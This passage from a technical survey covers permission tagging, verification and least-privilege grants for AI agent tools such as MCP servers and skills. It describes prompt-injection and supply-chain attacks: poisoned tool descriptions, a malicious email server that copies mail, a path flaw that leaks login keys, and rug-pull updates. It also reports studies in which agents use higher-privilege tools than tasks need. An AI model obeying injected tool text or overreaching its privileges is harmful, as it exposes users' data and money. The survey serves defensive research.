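The proposed remedy was a separate vocabulary for tools, with 14 tags based on what each tool provides. The `mail-create` tag covers writing an email as an editable draft, and sending it is a separate step that a person must approve. An invoice assistant with that tag could prepare a message to a supplier, but a poisoned description could not make it email the firm's invoices to a stranger. Magpie's tags only classify tools, so this protection comes from how the tool works, but a binding vocabulary could enforce the same limit.

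That example suggests splitting a tag when some common task needs one half but not the other. By that test, drafting and sending should have separate tags, as should reading accounts and changing them. AgentBound merges Android's precise and approximate location permissions into one, presumably because few agents need the distinction. Attaching a specific folder or website to a broad tag works better than creating thousands of separate tags.

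### Synonyms and unknown tags

Developers use different words for the same capability. The ClawHub proposal mapped common synonyms to its official tags, so `terminal` became `shell` and `web_fetch` became `network`. This is convenient, but it can discard useful information. The `network` tag's badge read "Web search/fetch", although searching and fetching carry different risks. A search usually goes to one provider, whereas a fetch may be able to send data to any address the attacker names.

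A word that matches nothing is a harder problem. An automated review of vincentkoc's code noted that it silently dropped unknown tags. Whether this is safe depends on what the tags do. Suppose the host permits a call only when the grant includes all of the tool's tags:

tags(tool) ⊆ grant(task)

If the developer of `pay_invoice` declares "network" and "payments", but the vocabulary has no "payments", the tool is left with only "network". Dropping the unknown tag understates what the tool can do, so any task with the network tag could then make payments.

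In AgentBound the same omission has the opposite effect, because a tag there grants the server access. A server that loses a tag loses the access that went with it, which will likely cause an error that somebody notices. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems that fail this way.

A registry can avoid the problem by rejecting unknown tags when the developer submits the manifest. AgentBound's manifest generator does this with its own drafts. The developer can correct a misspelling immediately, but can't register a tool with a new kind of power until someone extends the vocabulary.

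When a tool has no known tags, the host can assume it has every dangerous capability. Bernstein's *Capability matrix*, part of the documentation for a program that launches agents, describes a check for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination. The check treats any unknown tool as having all three. This will block some harmless tools, but it gives their developers a reason to declare accurate tags.

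Software bugs can also cause omissions. In an early version of the ClawHub proposal, a skill that had both old and new metadata sections could lose its tags, because the parser looked only in the old section. Programs using the API would have received an empty list for a skill whose author had declared everything correctly. An automated reviewer found the mistake and vincentkoc fixed it.

### Showing labels before enforcing them

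The case for showing labels first is mostly practical. vincentkoc argued that visible labels would reduce breakage and guide authors through the change. ClawHub's existing skills predated the tag vocabulary, so refusing every untagged skill on the first day would have disabled nearly the whole marketplace, and users might have responded by turning the check off.

A trial period also exposes gaps in the vocabulary while they are easy to fix. The ClawHub proposal gained its messaging and scheduling tags in revision on the day it was posted. Magpie's overloaded "setup" tag would have caused much more trouble if 24 tools had depended on it for their permissions.

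The argument against labels is that they protect only people who read them and act on them. They do nothing for a user whose agent installs a skill by itself, or who approved the skill months ago. An attacker can also easily leave a tag out. Omitting the shell tag makes a skill's page look cleaner, and the skill can still run commands. Under enforcement like AgentBound's, a skill that omitted the tag would have no access to the shell.

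Missing labels may do harm, since users can take a blank space as a sign of safety. The first version of ClawHub's badges displayed "No capabilities declared" when a skill had no tags, which would have been the case for almost every existing skill, including the malicious ones. Later, vincentkoc hid the panel in such cases instead of displaying "Unknown", which would have been more accurate. Hiding it removed the misleading message but still left users without a warning.

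Enforcement may also never arrive. ClawHub's proposal described visibility as a step toward enforcement, but months later the skill format had neither the tags nor a way to enforce them.

The two approaches can overlap. Bernstein's check has three modes: "enforce" refuses to start an agent with a dangerous combination of tools, "warn" starts it and records a warning, and "off" starts it normally. All three record what the check found. An operator could run the check in "warn" for a few weeks, see which legitimate work it would have blocked, and then switch to "enforce", which is the default. AgentBound also shortens the wait by generating draft manifests from existing source code, so a host need not depend on thousands of developers to write their own. Showing labels first seems reasonable if the operator sets a date for enforcement. Without a date, it mainly shifts security work onto users.

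### Tags for the invoice assistant

Suppose each of the assistant's four tools runs as its own MCP server and connects to one online service. The existing vocabularies would describe them roughly as follows:

| Tool | ClawHub's proposed tags | AgentBound's main entry | MCP annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_invoices` | network | `mcp.ac.network.client` | Read-only |
| `supplier_lookup` | network | `mcp.ac.network.client` | Read-only, open world |
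| `send_email` | network, messaging | `mcp.ac.network.client` | Not read-only, open world |
| `pay_invoice` | network | `mcp.ac.network.client` | Not read-only, open world, arguably destructive |

AgentBound's general entries are identical for all four tools, and only the concrete URLs differ. ClawHub's tags single out email but not payments. The annotations usefully separate tools that change things from those that do not, but a host could not rely on them to permit email while refusing payments.

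Tags based on what the agent can do give each tool a different one:

| Tool | Tag | What the tag covers | Concrete permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_invoices` | `private-data` | Reading the firm's records | Invoices in the firm's accounts, read-only |
| `supplier_lookup` | `network` | Exchanging data with an outside server when no other tag applies | The lookup provider's address |
| `send_email` | `external-messages` | Writing to people outside the firm | The firm's email account |
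| `pay_invoice` | `spending` | Moving the firm's money | The firm's payment account |

The definition of `network` has to be narrow. If it covered every internet connection, all four tools would need it, and withholding it would disable the assistant.

The attacker behind `supplier_lookup` doesn't need to lie in this manifest, because the tool needs only `network`, which it uses to contact the attacker's own server.

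## Checking that a tool's tags are true

The attacker behind `supplier_lookup` could submit an accurate manifest, but other attackers would gain from a false one. Suppose a currency converter running on the bookkeeper's computer declares only `network` but also reads files there. A host that relies on the manifest will allow the converter in tasks where nobody meant to expose those files. A false MCP annotation can also remove a safeguard. Vaughan explains in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) that the coding agent Codex CLI may approve a call automatically if the server marks the tool read-only.

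Systems can enforce permissions without checking that tools' tags are true. *APEX* (2026), for example, describes a system that checks every action an agent proposes against the user's task, but its threat model assumes that the registry of tools and their effects is correct.

Most false declarations are probably mistakes. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared what 49,943 OpenClaw skills declared in their descriptions and metadata with what their code and instructions did. It found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of the skills. A classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight and 18.9% to malicious intent. These labels are estimates, not confirmed attacks. The findings suggest that a host could not simply refuse every tool with a wrong declaration, because it would lose most of the marketplace.

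### Signatures and human review

A digital signature lets a host check who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A host that required Postmark's own signature would have rejected `postmark-mcp`, whose developer had no connection with Postmark. But the developer could have signed the package with his own key, and that signature would have been valid. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that, in general, a signature ties a manifest to a signer's name but does not show whether the skill behaves as the manifest claims.

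Metere therefore proposes that each manifest also record how thoroughly someone has checked the skill. The level determines when a person must approve an irreversible call, such as sending an email or making a payment:

| Level | What the level means | Irreversible calls that need approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified | Nobody has vouched for the skill | All |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its tags | Those outside the declared tags |
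| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests | Those outside the declared tags |
| Formal | A computer can check a proof that the skill stays within its tags | Those outside the declared tags |

Metere relaxes approval because people who have to approve everything stop reading the requests. The "formal" level was only an aspiration when Metere proposed it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) addresses how to produce the proof that level requires. One difficulty is that a skill's text is fixed, but the model that reads it may act differently each time.

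Human review is slow but feasible. Bühler and colleagues report that two of the AgentBound researchers each spent eight hours writing manifests by hand for 48 servers, a combined average of about 20 minutes per server. At that rate, reviewing a marketplace of 18,000 servers would take 6,000 hours. A large company could pay for that once, but it would have to repeat much of the work as developers released updates. A reviewer also needs the code, which the operator of a remote server may not provide.

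### Inferring tags from source code

AgentBound includes a program that drafts a manifest from a server's code and documentation. A small model, gpt-5-mini, writes five drafts, and a larger one, gpt-5, merges them while rechecking the code. Bühler and colleagues ran it on 296 popular servers. They generated manifests in AgentBound's vocabulary and, for comparison, in Android's, at a total cost of $99.25.

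Researchers sent the manifests for 96 servers to the servers' developers and got no reply about 74% of them. Developers accepted 17 manifests (17.7%) as correct and rejected 4 (4.2%), and another 4.2% were still under discussion. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based only on the 21 manifests that were accepted or rejected, which is a small sample. Developers who liked the manifest may have been more likely to answer. One rejected manifest was for a server that only called online services and so had no need to read files.

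The comparison with the 48 handwritten manifests is more informative. The program matched the human on 787 of 816 decisions (96.5%) about whether a server needed a particular permission. That figure makes the program look more accurate than it is, because most servers need only a few permissions and the rest are easy to rule out. The program produced a manifest identical to the handwritten one for 28 of the 48 servers. Of its 29 errors, 23 were omitted permissions and 6 were extra ones. The worst manifest lacked four permissions.

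In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' code with the descriptions that models see. Their program, DCIChecker, collects the code behind a tool, including helper functions up to three calls deep. It then asks a language model whether the description and the code agree and, separately, whether they disagree. If the answers conflict, a third prompt is used to decide between them.

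The wording of the question strongly affected accuracy. In a hand-checked sample of 400 tools, asking only about agreement found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about disagreement found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. Asking about both found 97.5% of the mismatches, and only 4% of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

The 97.5% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. DCIChecker had flagged half of the sample, but only about one in nine of the 17,030 tools with descriptions. If the error rates in each half of the sample hold for all those tools, DCIChecker found about 83% of the mismatches.

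DCIChecker flagged 9.93% of tools across 2,214 servers, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common mismatch was a description that promised features the code lacked, which is mainly a nuisance. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, and these are the ones a missing tag would hide.

All these programs read code without running it, so an attacker can hide some of what the code does. A malicious Google Maps server in AgentBound's tests assembled the attacker's address from a list of numbers, so the address never appeared in the code as text. The tag for outgoing connections would still have been correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which records that a skill sends data but not where. *SkillConsist* (2026) marks a declaration as supported, contradicted or unknown,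 so a host could send the unknown cases to a reviewer.

### Watching the tool run

A sandbox is a closed environment where a host can run a tool and record what it does. *MalSkillBench* describes a typical procedure for skills. The tester gives the agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose, then checks the records for network connections, opened files and commands. If a tool that declares no network access contacts a server, the tester has direct evidence that its manifest is false.

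Getting tools to run is harder than it sounds. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tried 91 popular repositories of MCP software and completed a basic scan of only 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. A deeper test ran 33 of the 35 again and compared the network access suggested by their tool names, descriptions and schemas with what the tools did:

| | Network activity seen | No network activity seen |
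| --- | --- | --- |
| Network access declared | 5 | 14 |
| Network access not declared | 4 | 10 |

In the four undeclared cases, either the descriptions left something out or the researchers' software misread them. In one, a desktop configuration tool tried to contact an outside server. The declarations in the 14 cases with no activity may still be true, since the tools may have needed a password or a different request before connecting.

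A clean test run cannot show that a manifest is complete. One rug pull that Bühler and colleagues describe changes a weather tool's description after the third call, so a test that made two calls would miss it. Tan and colleagues skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested deleting, writing or running things, because calling them could do damage, but those are often the tools a host most needs to know about.

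A sandbox also records only what happens on the computer where the tool runs. A test of `pay_invoice` would show a network connection but not the payment, so someone who knew what the bank's service does would have to add the `spending` tag.

### Filesystem capability laundering

A tool can have accurate tags and still reach much further than its description suggests. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, named one form of this "filesystem capability laundering" and defined it as:

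Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)

t is the tool and d is its deployment, which includes the server's version, its settings and the folder it is meant to work in. Reach(t) contains every file access that an attacker can cause by influencing the tool's arguments. B(t; d) contains the accesses that the tool's name, description, argument list and deployment justify. The tool launders filesystem capability if any access in Reach(t) is outside B(t; d).

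One example is `git_add` in Anthropic's Git server, which selects files for the next saved version of a project. Suppose the project folder contains only `budget.txt`, and the user's private login key is in another folder. Considering only which of the two files the tool may read:

B = {`budget.txt`}

Reach = {`budget.txt`, the login key}

`git_add` did not check that the files it received were inside the project. A poisoned web page could cause the agent to add the login key, and a second tool, which displays pending changes, would then copy the key into the agent's context. A tag for reading files would have been true, and the tool's author was not an attacker. This is another case of the confused deputy, with a file path in place of Hardy's billing file.

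Huang, Tang and colleagues built a system called MCP-FSD to find such tools. It works in four steps:

1. A language model looks through the server's code for arguments that lead to file operations, and for missing or faulty checks on them.
2. The system estimates B from the server's settings, the tool's description and argument list, and the files the server needs in order to run.
3. It places a fake credential outside that boundary and a harmless file inside it.
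4. It runs three tests. The attack must reveal the fake credential without a sandbox, an ordinary request must succeed inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary, and the attack must fail inside that sandbox.

The catalogue covered 21,097 servers from nine registries, but many were closed-source, remote or impossible to start. The researchers classified 4,806 servers, obtained code-analysis results for 4,292 and flagged 2,818 of those. The three tests confirmed 150 cases. In 144 of these, an ordinary file path was enough for the attack. The researchers reported 13 findings to developers, including two flaws in Anthropic's Git server that have since been fixed. They tested selected candidates, so the 150 cases do not measure how common the problem is.

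They measured the error rates of two of the system's classifiers against hand-labelled samples:

| Classifier | Sample | False alarms | Missed cases | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools that reach beyond their stated purpose | 300 | 1 | 6 | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Path checks that an attacker can bypass | 297 | 7 | 1 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were real, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flagged. Neither rate covers the estimate of a tool's boundary, B, whose accuracy the researchers did not measure. If the estimate is too narrow, the system will report legitimate access as a flaw. The researchers suggest that tools declare B in a new field listing the files they may read and write, so that the system doesn't have to guess it. Someone could then check the declaration, and the client could show it to the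 user and enforce it.

### Changes after approval

All of these checks describe a tool as it was when checked. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, its provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The provider still labels the tool version 1.0, so the user isn't asked to approve it again.

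*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists several other ways to do this. An attacker can replace the description, redirect the tool to a different server, or compromise a software library the tool uses. An attacker can also make the changes gradually, keeping each one too small to attract attention. When the catalogue appeared in March 2026, MCP clients did not alert users to changed definitions.

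The simplest remedy is to pin a digest. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. ETDI, the extension to MCP that Bhatt and colleagues designed, uses digests as follows:

1. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, argument list, version and permissions.
2. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version and a digest of the definition.
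3. When the client receives the definition again, it checks the signature and computes a new digest.
4. If the version is the same but the digest differs, the client records possible tampering and asks for approval again. It also asks when the version is newer.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made pinning somewhat easier by barring tool lists from varying between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A malicious server can still ignore that rule.

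A pinned definition would have exposed the altered description in Microsoft's invoice scenario. It would not necessarily expose the wallpaper tool, whose code changed while its definition stayed the same. Wes (2026) notes in a security newsletter article, *The dangerous part of the AI tool*, that a matching digest does not show which code is running. For software on the user's own computer, the host can pin the code and its libraries too. A firm that had pinned an earlier version of `postmark-mcp` would not have received the line that copied its email. The host cannot do this for a remote server, because it has no access to the code.

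Asking for approval after every change would bring back the problem of people approving without reading. Wes suggests renewing approval when a change affects what the tool may do, what data it handles, who receives the data, who may use the tool or when a person must confirm an action. A corrected spelling mistake would not qualify. When a new employee joins the accounts team, the tool would not need fresh approval, only a check that the employee may use it. The host should compare each new definition with the last one a person reviewed, because a long series of small changes can pass if it compares only with the previous release.

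### Leases that expire

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, address the remote case. Their system relies on attestation, in which a trusted component measures the software running on a machine and produces signed evidence of what it found. A tool call then needs a lease, a form of capability token that expires quickly. Take an agent that wants to update ticket T-17 in a support system:

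1. The host states the limits of the call, including the tool, the ticket, the permitted arguments and any other services that the tool may contact.
2. A verifier checks the evidence about the program that will handle the call, and signs a result with the time.
3. A lease issuer combines this result with the user's authorization. The lease names the program and the limits, and works only for the agent that requested it.
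4. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. It refuses the call if the program has changed, the evidence is too old or the request exceeds the limits.

Ding and colleagues compared the full system with four weaker ones on four kinds of ordinary task and six kinds of attack, and repeated each test ten times. OAuth, the baseline, is a common standard for letting one program use a service on a user's behalf. The response times are the 95th percentile, so 95% of normal calls were at least that fast:

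| System | Attacks blocked | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth only | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| OAuth with attestation when the agent connects | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Checks on the request and the order of calls | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| Short-lived capability token without attestation | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | 100% | 15.34 ms |

Every system completed all the ordinary tasks. Many of these attacks involved calling the wrong tool or calling tools in the wrong order, so a separate experiment is more relevant to changed code. In that experiment, the full system blocked all 190 attacks. Without attestation, it missed 30, all involving a compromised, substituted or mismatched program.

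When the gate accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attack that exploited the delay between the check and the call. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of them, and at 5,000 milliseconds none. An approval from last month is therefore much weaker protection than fresh evidence against a provider that can change its code at any time.

These results come from a prototype. The main experiments simulated the attestation, and the researchers devised the attacks themselves. The design assumes that every call passes through the gate and that the attacker does not control the gate. It is useful when someone breaks into an honest provider's server, or when the provider carelessly restores an old version. It would do little about `supplier_lookup`, whose provider is the attacker, because attestation would only confirm that the program is the one the verifier expects, and that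 program may have been malicious from the start.

### Missing tags and extra tags

If the host enforces the manifest, leaving out a tag can deny an attacker's tool the access it needs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a system that checks a skill's declared capabilities before installation and then runs the skill in a sandbox that blocks any it did not declare. In such a sandbox, a currency converter that declares only `network` cannot read the bookkeeper's files. AgentBound's program omitted 23 permissions, and those omissions would likewise have broken some honest servers without giving anyone extra access.

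Without enforcement, missing tags are a more serious problem than unused ones. Wu and colleagues found 135,187 capabilities that skills used without declaring them, and consider these more dangerous than declared capabilities that a skill never uses. Even with enforcement, a missing tag is dangerous if the sandbox cannot detect the capability, as when the manifest for `pay_invoice` omits `spending`. The host should assign such tags itself.

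When the sandbox enforces the manifest, a malicious author does better to declare too many permissions. If the currency converter declares that it reads files, AgentBound lets the agent ask the user to give the converter access to a folder, and a hurried user may agree. Code analysis can find a declared permission that the tool never uses, but this converter does read files, so its manifest is accurate and someone still has to ask why a currency converter needs to read files.

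## Deciding which tags a task is granted

Even when tags accurately describe what each tool can do, the host has to decide which tags a task may use. The goal is the smallest grant that lets the task finish, because any extra tag gives an attacker powers the task doesn't need.

### The smallest sufficient grant

A grant is minimal if the task can finish with it but would fail if any one of its tags were removed. The invoice assistant has four tags, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible grants, and the firm could try them all in a test environment. An assistant with 47 separately controlled tools has 2⁴⁷ possible grants, or about 141 trillion.

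Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a way to search such a large space. They represent a grant as a mask, a list with a 1 for each tool the agent may call and a 0 for each tool it may not. They then measure how much a task needs a tool by taking the tool away while keeping the others fixed:

necessity = P(success | tool available) − P(success | tool removed)

One example is an agent with 47 tools that must find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the terminal made no clear difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs, because the agent could read a copy of the logs instead. A grant based on past usage would have included the terminal, which can run any program.

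PRISM works as follows:

1. It runs tasks in a sandbox with all the tools, then resets the sandbox and repeats them with some tools missing. It concentrates on small sets of tools, risky tools and cases where the result is hard to predict.
2. It trains a model on the results to predict whether a task would succeed with a combination that nobody has tried.
3. It groups similar tasks into roles and searches for a small mask for each role. The search also tries to limit the blast radius, which is the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach by starting at the worst permitted tool and moving along links between tools' outputs and inputs.
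4. When a new task arrives, a router reads only its description and picks a role. If the router is unsure, PRISM grants the tools that the two likeliest roles share and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three benchmarks, with 512 sandbox runs for each benchmark:

| Method | Tools available | Tasks completed | Blast radius |
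| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tools | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Roles inferred from past calls | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Hand-written policies | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of the 486 attacks when it had all tools, and in 6.1% with PRISM. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that needed permission to change something.

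The language models in these tests are old, but the results varied little between them. The sandbox is a bigger concern because its tools return a narrower range of results than real ones do, so a tool that seems unnecessary there may be needed when something unusual happens. The prediction model was also less accurate on small sets of tools (81.4%) than when only one or two tools were missing (88.7%), and least privilege means granting small sets.

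A task may have no single smallest grant. In the bug-report example, PRISM also proposed letting the agent comment on an existing report instead of creating a new one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that choosing between such alternatives is a security decision with no standard rule, and recommends showing them to whoever approves the grant. Simple risk ratings can hide differences between grants. One of Microsoft's scales gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

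### Agents that use more access than they need

Instead of deciding which tags to grant, a host could offer every tool and rely on the agent to choose the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do so. Each of their 544 scenarios had three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while an untried lower-privilege tool remained.

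Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 more it switched to one after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in another 35 it switched after trying two.

When an agent switches to a more powerful tool after others fail, this is partly ordinary persistence, since a person whose first two tools had failed might do the same. But an attacker could exploit it by having a poisoned tool return fake errors to trigger the switch. The study did not test that attack.

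Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of unnecessary privileges. In one model, this training cut the score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of unnecessary privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer low privileges helped somewhat, though less after repeated errors. Training Qwen3-8B specifically to avoid unnecessary privileges reduced its rate to 27.0%, which is still too high for an agent with access to a bank account. The host therefore needs to decide which tags to grant itself.

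### A fixed policy

The simplest method is for an administrator to write the grants in advance. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving each agent a role with a pre-approved set of permissions, then narrowing the available tools further at each step. An attacker's text cannot change grants written before the task starts, and an auditor can read them.

In Luo and colleagues' comparison, hand-written policies in a system called Progent had a much smaller blast radius than roles inferred from past calls. Agents under these policies completed slightly fewer tasks than agents under PRISM, and the researchers attribute the difference to tasks the policies did not cover.

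A fixed policy also has to cover everything a role might do. A bookkeeping role must include `spending` because bookkeepers pay invoices, so the assistant would keep that tag even when asked only to summarize invoices. An administrator could write a separate policy for each kind of task, but someone or something would then have to match each request to the right policy.

A fixed policy is more useful as an upper limit. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a design in which the data owner sets a policy and each agent can have its own, which can remove permissions but never add any.

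### Deriving the grant from the request

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, add a limit for each request:

authority for this request ⊆ authority under the fixed policy

A gateway turns each request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action (such as reading, creating or exporting), the records involved, the largest permitted effect and an expiry time. The gateway hides tools that the certificate does not cover and checks the arguments of each proposed call. If the request is unclear, the gateway asks for clarification or prepares a draft for a person to review.

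Zhu and Wang tested this with certificates and plans written by three open-weight models. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts but executed no unsafe actions. It also completed no tasks without review in 108 ordinary trials, so the lack of unsafe actions is weak evidence that it can distinguish good actions from bad ones. It produced a draft in 36 of the ordinary trials, and most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call.

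The models were better at identifying the kind of action than its limits. In a separate test, they identified the kind correctly in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 involved a larger amount than the user requested. Stricter checks would have rejected all 40, but would have cut the share of ordinary trials that produced a draft from 33% to 14%.

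*APEX* derives something more detailed, which it calls a contract. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model converts the user's request into a graph of permitted actions and the sources of their arguments. For "pay this week's invoices", the contract might contain three parts:

1. Get the invoices from `read_invoices`.
2. Select those due this week.
3. Call `pay_invoice` with the amounts and account numbers on the selected invoices.

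APEX refuses any action not in the contract and any argument it cannot derive from the sources the contract names. It also plants traceable fake values in outside content. If one appears in a proposed call, the agent has used information that the task did not require. After a refusal, APEX tries to repair the call or replan the task, but it never changes the contract.

The researchers tested APEX on six benchmarks, including these four:

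| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, APEX | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, APEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 17.0% | 0% | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| ASB-OPI (attacker's tools alongside honest ones) | 59.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tools and metadata) | 36.2% | 0% | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| SkillInject (malicious skills) | 28.9% | 0.56% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

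Attacks adapted to the defenses also failed against APEX in the three benchmarks where the researchers report them in detail. On ASB-OPI, most of the protection came from deciding in advance what the task allowed. Removing the contract check raised the attack success rate to 57.6%, almost as high as with no defense, while removing the fake values made no difference.

These results are much stronger than Zhu and Wang's, though the two papers used different models and tests. APEX cannot fully express a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", because the user has let the email's author decide what the agent should do. It also does not cover harm from information that the task tells the agent to use. If the contract named `supplier_lookup` as the source of account numbers, a false number from that tool would pass.

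### Revealing risky tools only when needed

A grant can also change during a task. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose risk-aware causal gating, which hides a risky tool until the next step needs it and someone has authorized its use. Each tool's entry lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorization it requires. For example, a tool that transfers funds might require the fact `payment_confirmed`. At each step:

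1. The system searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal. It chooses the one with the lowest score, where score = number of tools + λ × total risk. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets λ, the weight given to risk.
2. It finds the next usable tools in that sequence and hides any risky ones whose authorization is missing.
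3. If no tools remain, it shows one that can obtain the missing authorization, such as a confirmation request to the user. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 100 simulated tools and 240 attacks. Their test agent obeyed every injected instruction it could. When it saw every tool, it carried out all the attacks. Under an earlier method, which showed only the tools needed next but ignored risk, it carried out 25% of them. Under risk-aware gating, it carried out none and still completed every task. The attack success rates for seven language models were also 25% under the earlier method and 0% under risk-aware gating.

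The attack success rate of zero follows almost directly from the design, since an agent cannot call a tool that the host has withheld. The 25% rate reflects the benchmark, in which the researchers gave 20 of the 80 attacked tasks a risky shortcut. Tests under other conditions were more informative. When attackers could forge the authorization facts, their success rate returned to 25%. When λ was only 0.5, the system kept planning to use shortcuts that it then had to block, and half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

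For the invoice assistant, `payment_confirmed` should come from the bookkeeper or the firm's own records, never from `supplier_lookup`. Gating does not check the arguments passed to an authorized tool, so it would not catch a false account number.

### Asking the user

The user knows best what a request means, but people tire of answering permission prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Of the 16 people in its study, 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully.

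Their system, ConLeash, offers choices of different sizes. If an agent wants to read one file, the user might allow that file, its folder or a wider area. These choices form a lattice, a structure that orders permissions by how much they allow. ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the call does. An earlier approval covers a new call only if it covers all four:

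new call ⊑ approval ⇔ source ⊑ source′ and destination ⊑ destination′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

Here ⊑ means "is no broader than", and the primes mark the approval's properties. ConLeash finds the most specific rules that cover the call and follows them if they agree. If they conflict or no rule applies, it asks the user and saves the answer as a new rule. Users can also set prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files outside a project folder. These prohibitions override any approval.

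Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 simulated sessions, where it made the right decision on 98.2% of steps. They then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their count, 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these (95.5%). "Always Allow" caught none, and Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges each call, caught six. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers labeled the calls using its own definition of a boundary, while Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves.

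In the user study, people chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but with ConLeash that choice covered only a limited set of calls. ConLeash used earlier answers to approve 41.9% of calls without asking, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. The study is good evidence that people will use narrower permissions when a prompt offers them, but weaker evidence that they would notice an attack. ConLeash's threat model also excludes malicious MCP servers. It uses a language model to classify each call, partly from the tool's own specification, so a poisoned tool might be able to influence the classification.

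### Whether a model may write the policy

Deciding which tags to grant for a request usually requires a language model. One objection is that this is circular, because the host needs a policy to protect against text that misleads a model, and the same text could mislead the model that writes the policy.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes having a model write a policy for each request, and acknowledges that more context makes the policy more accurate but easier to compromise. Developers can specify which context the model may trust.

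Experimental evidence also supports the objection. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a system that shows a model conversations in which an attack succeeded and asks it to write rules against similar attacks. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) found that one successful injection could make this system write a rule so broad that it blocked legitimate requests. The rule still stopped the original attack, so the attacker could disrupt work but did not gain extra access. The system sometimes wrote overly broad rules even without an attacker.

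The usual defense is to keep untrusted text away from the policy writer. *Sapien* (2026) gives its policy writer only the user's request and the tools' documentation, because it assumes the model cannot resist injection. Text that arrives later may affect whether a call satisfies the rules, but it cannot change them. *APEX* makes the same argument for its contracts. This protects the policy from injections in web pages, emails and tool outputs, since the policy is written before the agent reads them.

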